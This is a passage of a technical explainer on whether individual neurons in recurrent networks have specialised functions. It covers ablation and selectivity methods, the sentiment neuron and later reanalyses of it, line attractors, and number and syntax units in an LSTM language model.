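# Do individual neurons in recurrent networks have specialised functions?

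## Recurrent networks and the three tests of a neuron's function

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, a sound recording or the moves of a game, one element at a time. The network keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state, and at each step it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the next element. Each position in the list is a neuron (many papers say "unit" or "cell"), and the number there at a given step is the neuron's activation.

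Training gradually adjusts the connections between neurons until the network's output is good, without assigning any neuron a function. The neurons develop whatever activations help produce that output. Some neurons' activations nevertheless track something a person could name, such as whether a review is favourable. Such a neuron might have a function of its own. It might also be a by-product, or one of many neurons that together represent something, which researchers call a distributed representation. Distinguishing these possibilities takes several kinds of evidence, which often conflict.

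### How a recurrent network computes

In the simplest design, two equations describe the whole network:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t))

y(t) = V h(t)

Here h(t) is the hidden state at step t, x(t) is the input and y(t) is the output. The matrix W holds the recurrent weights, and its entry in row i and column j is how strongly neuron j at one step affects neuron i at the next. U holds the input weights, and V holds the readout weights, which turn the hidden state into the output. The network uses the same weights at every step. The activation function f acts on each neuron separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum before applying f.

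A single ReLU neuron is enough to show how memory works. With an input weight of 1 and a recurrent weight of 1, it keeps a running total of its positive inputs. If the recurrent weight is 0.5 instead, the neuron loses half of that total at each step.

A plain recurrent network overwrites every neuron at every step. It is also hard to train to connect distant events, because the correction signals usually shrink towards zero as they pass back through many steps. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes these problems and compares two later designs that address them, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both add gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step, mainly from the current input and the previous hidden state.

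In an LSTM, each neuron has a memory cell. A forget gate multiplies the cell's old content, an input gate multiplies the new content, and the cell stores the sum. An output gate then sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. A neuron can therefore hold something for a long time without any trace of it in its output, so it matters whether a researcher records the cell's content or the output. A GRU has no separate cell. Its update gate, z, keeps a share 1 − z of the neuron's previous activation and adds a share z of a newly computed candidate. A reset gate controls how much of the previous hidden state goes into that candidate. If z stays at 0.01, a neuron still has about 37% of its original content after a hundred steps.

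### What activations, ablations and weights can establish

The easiest test is to record a neuron's activation while the network runs on many inputs, and check whether it rises and falls with some property of the input or the task. The strength of that relation is the neuron's selectivity for the property. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties, or takes part in several tasks, has mixed selectivity.

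A neuron's selectivity shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to models that encode linguistic properties their training task doesn't require. Neurons that are not individually selective can also carry information together. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, task variables can still be read from the population after researchers leave out the individually selective neurons. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review experiments on image classifiers in which a neuron's selectivity for one class of image had little relation to how much accuracy the network lost without it. The relation was still weak when only the loss on the worst-affected class was counted, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.22.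 Some highly selective neurons were critical for their class, but many were unimportant.

To find out whether a network uses a neuron, researchers have to interfere with that neuron. Ablation means fixing a neuron's activation, usually at zero or at its average, and checking what the network can no longer do. A neuron or group of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when all the other neurons are ablated.

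Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, measured both properties. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, is not recurrent, but the same definitions apply to recurrent networks. They found six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Ablating the six shifted the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means no change. They then kept the six, along with four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers. This shifted the predictions by only 0.053. Any six neurons would pass this sufficiency test if the model could do without those layers, so Shilov and colleagues also ablated everything in the layers except the four generally important neurons, which shifted the predictions by 3.15.

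A neuron counts as specialised if it is selective for one property and removing it mainly harms the behaviour that depends on that property, however large or small the harm. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed neurons one at a time from a small classifier of handwritten digits. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and ruined recognition of 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1. The second neuron is the better candidate for a specialist because its effect is narrower, although the network depends far more on the first.

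Even a clean ablation result does not establish the neuron's role. A behaviour may collapse because the neuron carried the relevant information, or because it supplied a constant signal that many other neurons relied on. The rest of the system also responds to the damage. Hu and colleagues cite the zebra finch, whose song breaks down at once when experimenters briefly silence a brain region but recovers after they destroy it. The brief silencing disrupted circuits further along, which made the region seem more important to song than it is. In artificial networks too, later components sometimes compensate for part of an ablation's effect, even without retraining.

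Weights are a different kind of evidence because, together with the equations, they determine everything the network will do. They show which neurons can affect which others, and with what sign, but they don't directly show which connections matter on real inputs. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes pairs of neurons in adjacent layers that are never active at the same time. The weight between them can usually change without altering the network's output, so a large weight may belong to a connection that never carries a signal.

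Summary measures of the weights can partly predict how much a neuron matters. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more digit classifiers and found that the further a neuron's incoming weights had moved from their random starting distribution, the more accuracy the network tended to lose when that neuron was removed. This measure doesn't show what the neuron does, and researchers disagree about whether close study of the weights alone can.

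Comparing networks does not settle whether individual neurons have specialised functions either, because two networks can learn the same task with different weights. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports that changing the task's complexity shifts variation in the weights and variation in the dynamics in opposite directions, so networks' dynamics can become more alike while their weights become less alike.

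### Why single neurons might be meaningful units

All of this assumes that individual neurons are meaningful units to study. A hidden state of two numbers is a point in a plane, and any pair of axes can describe that point. It is not obvious that the two axes corresponding to neurons deserve special attention.

In a purely linear network, one without the function f, they deserve none. Take any invertible matrix A and define a new hidden state g = A h. Replace W by A W A⁻¹, U by A U, and V by V A⁻¹. Then

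g(t+1) = A W A⁻¹ g(t) + A U x(t) = A (W h(t) + U x(t)) = A h(t+1),

and the output V A⁻¹ g(t) equals V h(t) at every step, for every input. Such a replacement is a change of basis, and there are infinitely many.

A network of two neurons shows the consequence. Suppose neuron 1 holds p, a fading record of one input, and neuron 2 holds q, a fading record of another. Their recurrent weights to themselves are 0.9 and 0.5, they have no connection to each other, and the output is p. Anyone would call these neurons specialised, and ablating neuron 2 doesn't change the output. Now suppose the neurons hold p + q and p − q instead. Each has a recurrent weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.2 to the other, and the output is half the sum of the two, since ½(p + q) + ½(p − q) = p. No experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish this network from the original. Yet both neurons now have mixed selectivity, ablating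 either one disrupts the output, and the neurons are connected to each other.

ReLU removes most of this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons in the original network receive total inputs of −1 and −2. ReLU sets both to zero. The mixed neurons receive the sum and difference of those inputs, −3 and 1, which ReLU turns into 0 and 1. For the mixed network to match the original, a fixed matrix would have to turn the activations (0, 0) into (0, 1), which no matrix can do.

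Two kinds of change leave the output of a recurrent ReLU network the same, which are reordering neurons along with all their connections and rescaling a neuron by a positive factor. For example, doubling every weight into neuron 1 and halving every weight out of it doubles its activation and alters nothing else. (Its weight to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so it stays the same.) Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, show that combinations of reordering and positive rescaling are the only invertible linear maps that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) includes a proof that these combinations leave the output of a recurrent ReLU network unchanged. Because rescaling can make a neuron's activation larger and its readout weight smaller,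 or the reverse, the raw size of either is by itself weak evidence of the neuron's importance.

Other activation functions impose similar limits. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag studied recurrent networks with odd activation functions, such as tanh. Outside special cases, the input–output behaviour of such a network determines its weights, except that the neurons can be reordered and the sign of each can be flipped. A network of two neurons then has eight equivalent versions.

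For ReLU networks, the rule generally holds, with exceptions. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove for layered, non-recurrent networks that every architecture with at least two neurons in the input layer and each hidden layer has networks whose behaviour fixes the weights up to reordering and rescaling. They also construct networks whose weights can vary in other ways without changing the behaviour, even though no neuron can be removed. Another exception occurs when every neuron stays above zero on all the inputs a network receives. ReLU then has no effect, so the network is linear on those inputs and its weights can again vary in some of the ways a linear network's can.

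That exception also shows why ReLU permits specialised neurons without guaranteeing them. As long as p stays larger than q and both stay positive, a ReLU network can work just as well with the mixed neurons p + q and p − q. The activation function gives each neuron its own identity, but whether that identity matches anything a person could describe depends on the solution that training found.

Experiments fit this reading. Godfrey and colleagues rotated the axes of the hidden layers in image classifiers and counted how many of the new axes matched a human concept. The count fell in layers with a ReLU but not in layers without one, so real neurons in ReLU layers are more interpretable than arbitrary mixtures of them. The researchers also joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. Accuracy fell noticeably more when the connection could only reorder and rescale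 neurons than when it could mix them freely, so one network's neurons are not just a reordered and rescaled version of another's. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion: the choice of axes matters, but good performance does not require a particular choice.

### How an ablation can mislead

An ablation replaces the neuron's activation with another value, and the result can depend heavily on that value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over some set of inputs, and resampling uses its activation on a different input.

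Setting a ReLU neuron to zero is a natural way to turn it off if it is usually inactive, but it is a drastic change if the neuron's activation stays near 2.5 whatever the input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found this second case in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. By the usual standards, the selected neurons had passed the test. Yavuz then replaced their activations with their values from other questions, and with their average over other questions. The answers barely changed, because the neurons had nearly the same activation on every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about specific capitals.

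Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, explain such gaps by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Ablation removes the information the neuron was providing, and it can also do harm by pushing the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. In one test, they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model whose next-word accuracy is normally 60%. Accuracy fell to 48% when they replaced the activations with zeros, to 50% with means, and to between 18% and 27% with activations resampled from random text.

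Mean ablation is not neutral either. A neuron that is always at 0 or 1 may have a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. Resampling supplies wrong information instead of removing information, which may be what a researcher wants when testing whether a neuron carries content. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that does the least damage, so that the remaining damage reflects the missing information as far as any constant allows. In practice, agreement between several methods is stronger evidence than a large effect under one.

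Redundancy is a harder problem because no choice of replacement value solves it. Suppose a network must remember whether a certain symbol has appeared. Two neurons both go to 1 when it does and stay there, and the network answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 0.4. With one neuron ablated, the sum still reaches 1 and the network answers correctly, but with both ablated, it always answers "no". Each neuron is perfectly selective and sufficient, but neither is necessary, so a researcher who ablates one neuron at a time will conclude that the memory is somewhere else. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats this as a general weakness of any method based on what would have happened without one component, because when several causes are each sufficient for an effect, the method misses them all.

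In a recurrent network, the duration of an ablation also matters, because the same neuron can be dispensable under a brief ablation but necessary under a lasting one. In a version of the example where each neuron's next activation is the average of the two current ones, setting one neuron to zero for a single step leaves both at 0.5 at the next step. Their sum is 1, so the memory survives. If the same neuron is held at zero throughout, the other's activation halves at every step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. After two steps the sum is below 0.4 and the memory is lost.

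Redundancy of this kind is common in trained networks. In the digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, removing certain pairs of neurons did more harm than the two single removals combined. For one pair, more than half of the sixes were misclassified only when both neurons were removed. Shilov and colleagues describe their six neurons as "redundant voting", because removing any one did almost no damage but removing several disrupted the prediction. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group in three small language models, overwriting the neurons with activations from a related question to change the model's answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

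Joint ablations are therefore essential, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each added neuron. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) instead ask which neurons tend to be present in the combinations that still perform the task. A necessary neuron is nearly always present, one that interferes is nearly always absent, and an incidental one is present about half the time. In the small network they studied, many strongly active neurons were incidental.

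Another option is to ablate a direction, a weighted combination of neurons treated as one variable, which removes a signal from all the neurons that carry it at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating one neuron that distinguished grammatical words from content words changed a language model's predictions negligibly, while removing the corresponding direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

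Groups of neurons can also form modules, which are either structural or functional. A structural module is a group whose neurons are more densely connected to one another than to the rest of the network. Researchers often measure this from the weights, using a score called Q. A functional module is a group that performs its own sub-task, however it is wired.

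## The sentiment neuron and what its removal showed

### Readable neurons in character-level models

Much of the interest in single neurons goes back to recurrent language models that read text one character at a time and predict the next. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such models on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. To see what an LSTM's neurons were doing, they coloured each character of a text by the tanh of a single neuron's cell content, from red at −1 to blue at +1. The colours make it visible when a neuron follows something recognisable in the text.

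One neuron's activation started high on each line and fell with every character until the next line break, so it effectively counted line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets after an "if" in the code. Another became more active as the code became more deeply indented. Most neurons had no pattern a person could identify, and Karpathy estimated that about 5% were interpretable.

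The quotation neuron stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspected that the neuron developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones. This is plausible, because a neuron that switches on at the opening mark and stays on until the closing one works for a quotation of any length. Some of the network's forget gates were open nearly all the time, which lets a cell keep its content almost indefinitely.

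All this evidence comes from the activations of neurons that people picked out because they looked meaningful. The LSTM beat a model limited to the previous 20 characters, most clearly on characters that depend on distant text, such as brackets. So the network uses long-range information, but the comparison doesn't show that it uses these neurons to do so.

### One neuron that predicts sentiment

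Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a neuron that tracked sentiment, which is much more abstract than a quotation mark. Their network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 neurons. In this LSTM variant, the current character also changes how the previous hidden state feeds into the gates and the new content. They trained the network for a month to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The training included no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

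They then tested whether the hidden state could serve as a summary of a text. After the network read a review, they passed the final values of all 4,096 cells through tanh and fed the results to a simple classifier. The classifier multiplies each neuron's value by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the review is positive. They trained it with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute sizes to the error and so pushes many weights to exactly zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few neurons, and one of them was highly predictive of sentiment by itself.

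On IMDB movie reviews, the distribution of that neuron's final values had two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold between them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues concluded that this neuron's value contained almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

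A classifier trained with an L1 penalty is good at finding the neuron that carries sentiment most strongly, but its weights reveal little about how many others carry it more weakly. Suppose one neuron carries sentiment at full strength and a hundred others carry it at a fifth of that strength. To get the same total signal from the weaker neurons, the classifier needs weights that sum to five times as much, however it divides them, so the penalty is five times as large. It will therefore rely on the strong neuron even if the others contain the same information.

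Radford and colleagues also held the neuron at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. At +1 the network produced reviews like one that begins "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The researchers published random samples rather than a measured success rate, but the effect is easy to see. The experiment shows that the rest of the network responds to this neuron, which colouring text by the neuron's activation could not show. It is not evidence that the network needs the neuron, since changing the values of other neurons might have the same effect.

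Radford and colleagues offered two guesses about why sentiment ended up in a single neuron, but did not test either. Sentiment is probably very useful for predicting what comes next in a review, and an LSTM's gates may favour storing it in a single neuron. Each cell has its own gates, so a network can most easily protect a quantity from being overwritten by storing it in a cell of its own.

### Removing the neuron from the classifier

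Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked the result by retraining the network and reanalysing the weights Radford and colleagues had released. The retrained network also had one neuron that stood out in the classifier, but with the opposite sign, so high values indicated negative sentiment. A version retrained at NVIDIA showed the same reversal. As in the tanh networks described earlier, reversing a neuron's sign along with the relevant weights leaves an LSTM's behaviour unchanged, so training can produce either sign.

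The network as a whole is also reproducibly useful for classifying sentiment. In *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), Puri, Kirby and colleagues retrained the 4,096-neuron design on the same reviews under several training settings. Classifiers built on those networks scored between 91.7% and 92.5% on IMDB, compared with 92.8% for the original.

For their main test, Donnelly and Roegiest used the released weights and trained three classifiers on each of four collections of reviews: one with all the neurons, one with all but the sentiment neuron, and one with only the sentiment neuron. Their IMDB figures differ slightly from the original ones because they split the data differently.

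| Accuracy (%) | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 neurons | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron removed | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank accuracy rose very slightly. Of the four tests in the bottom row, the neuron alone came closest to matching the full hidden state on IMDB, the source of the original headline figure. On the other three, it was about three points less accurate than the full hidden state.

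Sentiment information was spread widely across neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen neurons and repeated this 1,000 times, drawing a new set each time. Most of the classifiers beat the sentiment neuron alone. Only about one draw in 40 would include that neuron, so its presence can't explain the result. Comparing 100 neurons with one favours the larger group, but the result does refute the claim that nearly all the information is in one neuron.

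A hundred poor predictors can together match a good one. Suppose sentiment is +1 or −1, and each of 100 neurons holds that value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. The sign of any one neuron is right only 58% of the time. Averaging all 100 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign of the average is right 98% of the time. Real neurons' noise is not independent, so the gain is smaller in practice, but a classifier can still use the same effect.

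The sentiment neuron is therefore enough for good predictions but not necessary for them. It is enough only in the sense that its final value summarises the review's sentiment well. The other 4,095 neurons were all running while the network read the review, and nothing shows that the sentiment neuron could have computed that value without them.

The claim that the neuron is not necessary is also narrow, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's inputs before training a new classifier. They did not ablate it inside the network. The sentiment neuron still influenced the other neurons at every step while the network was reading, so some of the information found in them may have come from it. Testing whether the network can follow sentiment without this neuron would require holding it at a neutral value throughout the reading, then checking what the remaining neurons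 contain and how well the network still predicts text. Neither paper reports that experiment. The evidence supports the conclusions that the final hidden state holds sentiment redundantly and that the network responds to the neuron when someone forces its value.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* found similar redundancy in a non-recurrent language model. It suggests that a neuron's activation can be reliable evidence that the model is using some feature, even if the model would still work without that neuron.

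Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the hidden state depends heavily on the most recent text. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford collection, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding one word barely affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten reduced it to about 50%. Classifiers that used the average hidden state over the whole text lost far less accuracy. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of their neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. The sentiment of the current sentence is more useful for predicting the next character than the sentiment of the whole review.

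### Sentiment as a position on a line

A network trained to classify the sentiment of a text has to add up evidence over the whole text. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied such networks in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, analysing the hidden state as a whole rather than single neurons. They trained four designs, including LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks, on three collections of reviews. The individual neurons looked hard to interpret at a glance, but the hidden state as a whole was much simpler. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the hidden state's variation.

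They then searched for fixed points, hidden states h that stay almost the same when the network receives no input (F(h, 0) ≈ h, where F is the network's update rule). For each network they found about 500, which lay close to a single curve. A hidden state away from the curve moves quickly towards it, then hardly moves along it. This arrangement, called a line attractor, can store one continuous number as a position along the curve. A word like "great" pushes the state towards one end and a word like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words leave it roughly where it was. The readout weights point along the line, so the final position determines the predicted sentiment.

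The network behaves almost linearly near any fixed point, so we can calculate how long a disturbance lasts. A disturbance along certain directions shrinks by a constant factor λ at each step (one word) and lasts about τ = 1/|ln |λ|| steps. That is between one and two words for λ = 0.5 and about a thousand for λ = 0.999. In the Yelp network, disturbances lasted about 1,000 words along the slowest-decaying direction and about 100 along the next two. The average Yelp review has 175 words, so very few directions can carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

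The same approximation gives the lasting effect of a single word. If the word initially changes the hidden state by u, the change that remains is r(ℓ·u), where ℓ·u is how much of the initial change enters the slowest direction and r is the direction in which the network stores it. The product ℓ·u had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral words, and r pointed along the line, so the network in effect counts positive and negative words.

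On Yelp, a classifier that ignores word order scored 93.37% and the LSTM scored 95.05%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that phrases like "not bad" made the difference, though on IMDB the classifier that ignores word order beat all four networks. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) followed up with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. A GRU trained on this task again had a line attractor, and activity along separate directions represented the two modifiers and faded quickly. With more than two categories, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the general rule as N − 1 dimensions for N categories, so three categories need a triangle.

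The line attractor and the sentiment neuron are geometrically compatible explanations. The line runs along a direction in which each neuron has some weight. If nearly all the weight falls on one neuron, the line runs along that neuron's axis, and the two explanations describe the same thing. If 4,096 neurons share the weight equally, each supplies 1/4,096 of the signal, so there is a line but no sentiment neuron, and ablating one neuron would have almost no effect. The results from the Amazon network suggest something in between, with a large weight on one neuron and small weights on many others.

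The accounts disagree about where to look for sentiment in a network and what to expect from an ablation. The evidence can't settle this because it comes from different networks trained on different tasks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't break down their line attractors by neuron, and nobody in these studies looked for a line attractor in the Amazon network. Sentiment could also lie along a direction to which a few neurons contribute most, and a result from GPT-2 small, which is not recurrent, makes this less surprising. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models (2023)* reports that the model represents sentiment along one direction and that a small minority of neurons write to it far more strongly than the rest. Some of these neurons are interpretable, including one that activates on words like "however" after something negative.

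### Whether selective neurons matter more

The doubts about the sentiment neuron belong to a wider argument about selective neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each neuron in an image classifier was for one class of image, and then how much damage its ablation did. Their index was

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

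where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average over all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues found the same result when they replaced the selectivity index with a measure that also counts a neuron's information about several classes.

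In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) mention sentiment neurons and parentheses neurons among the readable neurons that had attracted much attention, but their experiments included neither. All the networks they tested were non-recurrent image classifiers, and they warn that selectivity for a class may not behave like selectivity for other features. A neuron in a recurrent network may also have to hold information for hundreds of steps, which neurons in these classifiers don't have to do. The results are a good reason not to assume that a readable neuron is important, but they don't show that the readable neurons of an LSTM are unimportant.

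*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes conflicting results about selectivity. Some researchers who removed many neurons together found that it was mildly beneficial, and one found that neurons selective for the orientation of edges mattered more than others. Leavitt and Morcos blame the conflict on the reliance on removing single neurons, which is misleading because of redundancy. They instead penalised selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need class-selective neurons, and in some cases did better without them. Selectivity may still help at the start, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found it important in the first passes through the training data.

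Experiments on transformers, the non-recurrent design behind most current language models, show that some groups of neurons matter far more than others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tested 2,672 neurons in the small model Pythia-160M that had close counterparts in GPT-2. Ablating these neurons, about 7% of those in their layers, damaged predictions much more than ablating random groups of the same size from the same layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Both studies chose neurons because they recur across models, not because they are interpretable, so the results don't contradict Morcos and colleagues, but they do rule out the idea that all neurons are about equally dispensable.

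The importance of a single neuron can be difficult to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked the neurons of a language model by their effect on reasoning, once on each half of the data. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons. Adding up the individual scores was also a poor way to estimate a group's importance, because the sum usually had the opposite sign to the effect of ablating the whole group.

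Two studies of recurrent systems reached conclusions similar to those of Morcos and colleagues. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to stop at a reward on a track by tracking the distance travelled. Two directions in the network's activity encoded location, but a neuron's contribution to them poorly predicted its influence on behaviour. The researchers could predictably move the stopping place by manipulating fewer than 2% of the neurons, chosen for their effect on behaviour. They needed larger groups when they chose neurons by their contribution to the two directions. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) describes a recurrent model in which some neurons activate one after another, marking the passage of time. No single removal did much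 harm, and the two most harmful removals were of neurons outside that sequence.

However, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models (2019)* describes an LSTM in which removing one neuron can badly damage its handling of grammatical number.

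## Neurons that track grammar in LSTM language models

### Two neurons that carry number over a distance

An English verb agrees with its subject in number, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". Predicting the right form is harder when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must be singular even though the last noun before it is plural. A network that reads one word at a time must store the number of "boy" for several words and ignore the number of "cars".

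In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues worked out how one LSTM makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The network has two layers of 650 neurons each. Other researchers had trained it to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement. Lakretz and colleagues generated test sentences from templates, ranging from "The boy greets the guy" to "The boy near the car kindly greets the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The network got a sentence right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

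They then ablated each of the 1,300 neurons in turn, setting its activation to zero while the network read the sentences. Only two neurons, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the harder sentences when ablated. Ablating neuron 776 had this effect when the subject was plural, and ablating neuron 988 had it when the subject was singular. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%. Nobody reported this ablation experiment for the sentiment neuron.

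| Sentence type | Accuracy, all neurons (%) | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

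Ablating a single neuron can lower accuracy even when no second noun comes before the verb. In sentences like "The boys openly and deliberately greet the guy", ablating neuron 776 lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 79.2%. In the singular version, ablating neuron 988 lowered it from 98.7% to 82%.

Ablating either of these two neurons harms performance mainly on subjects of one number, singular or plural, which is good evidence that the neurons carry information about number. If a neuron only supplied a constant signal that the rest of the network relied on, ablating it should harm performance on singular and plural subjects alike. These neurons are specialised by this report's definition.

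On sentences from real text, ablating neuron 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Ablating neuron 988, the singular neuron, had no comparable effect, so a researcher who tested only on real text would have missed it.

### From "boy" to "greets", step by step

An LSTM cell updates its content c and produces its output h as follows:

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) c̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) tanh(c(t))

Here f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates, and c̃ is the candidate new content. Lakretz and colleagues first worked out how the gates would have to behave to store grammatical number reliably, then recorded their actual behaviour and found that it closely matched.

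When the network reads "boy" in the sentence "The boy near the cars greets", neuron 988's forget gate is near 0, which clears the cell's previous content. The input gate opens because the subject is singular, and the cell takes on a strongly negative value. Over "near the cars", the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the cell keeps its content and adds almost nothing new. Even with the forget gate at 0.95, the cell would still hold 86% of its content after those three words.

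The network has to predict the verb immediately after reading "cars", so the output gate must be open at that word. The neuron then passes its negative value to the output layer, and its weights to singular verb forms are also negative. The product is positive, which makes "greets" more likely than "greet". Neuron 776 does the same for plural subjects.

The recorded gates differed from the ideal only on the word right after the subject, where the input gate was low but not fully closed. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this might help with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number, though they call the idea speculative.

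The plural neuron's input gate opens for "cars" in "The cars near the boy", but has to stay shut for the same word in "The boy near the cars". The word alone can't determine what the gate should do, so these gates must also depend on some record of where the network is in the sentence.

### The syntax neuron

To look for such a record, Lakretz and colleagues marked how many grammatical phrases were still open at each word in a separate set of sentences. This count is a rough measure of a word's depth of nesting. Because depth tends to rise along a sentence, they picked 4,033 words so that depth and position were not correlated. They then trained a linear model to predict depth from the activations of all the neurons. The model explained about 85% of the variation in depth, and a small group of neurons had unusually large weights.

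None of this involved singular or plural, yet ablating the whole group impaired agreement across an intervening noun more than ablating random groups of the same size. The effect was clear for "The boy near the cars greets" (p < 0.001) and marginal for "The boys near the car greet" (p = 0.052).

The activity of one neuron in the group, neuron 1150, was easy to interpret. It rose from the subject to the main verb and then dropped sharply. This happened even when two other nouns and two other verbs came in between, so the drop was not simply a response to the next verb after the subject.

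The weights connect this neuron to the two number neurons. For every connection into the number neurons' gates, the researchers multiplied the weight by the sending neuron's maximum activity, then measured how far each product lay from the average, in standard deviations. Neuron 1150 stood far outside the normal range:

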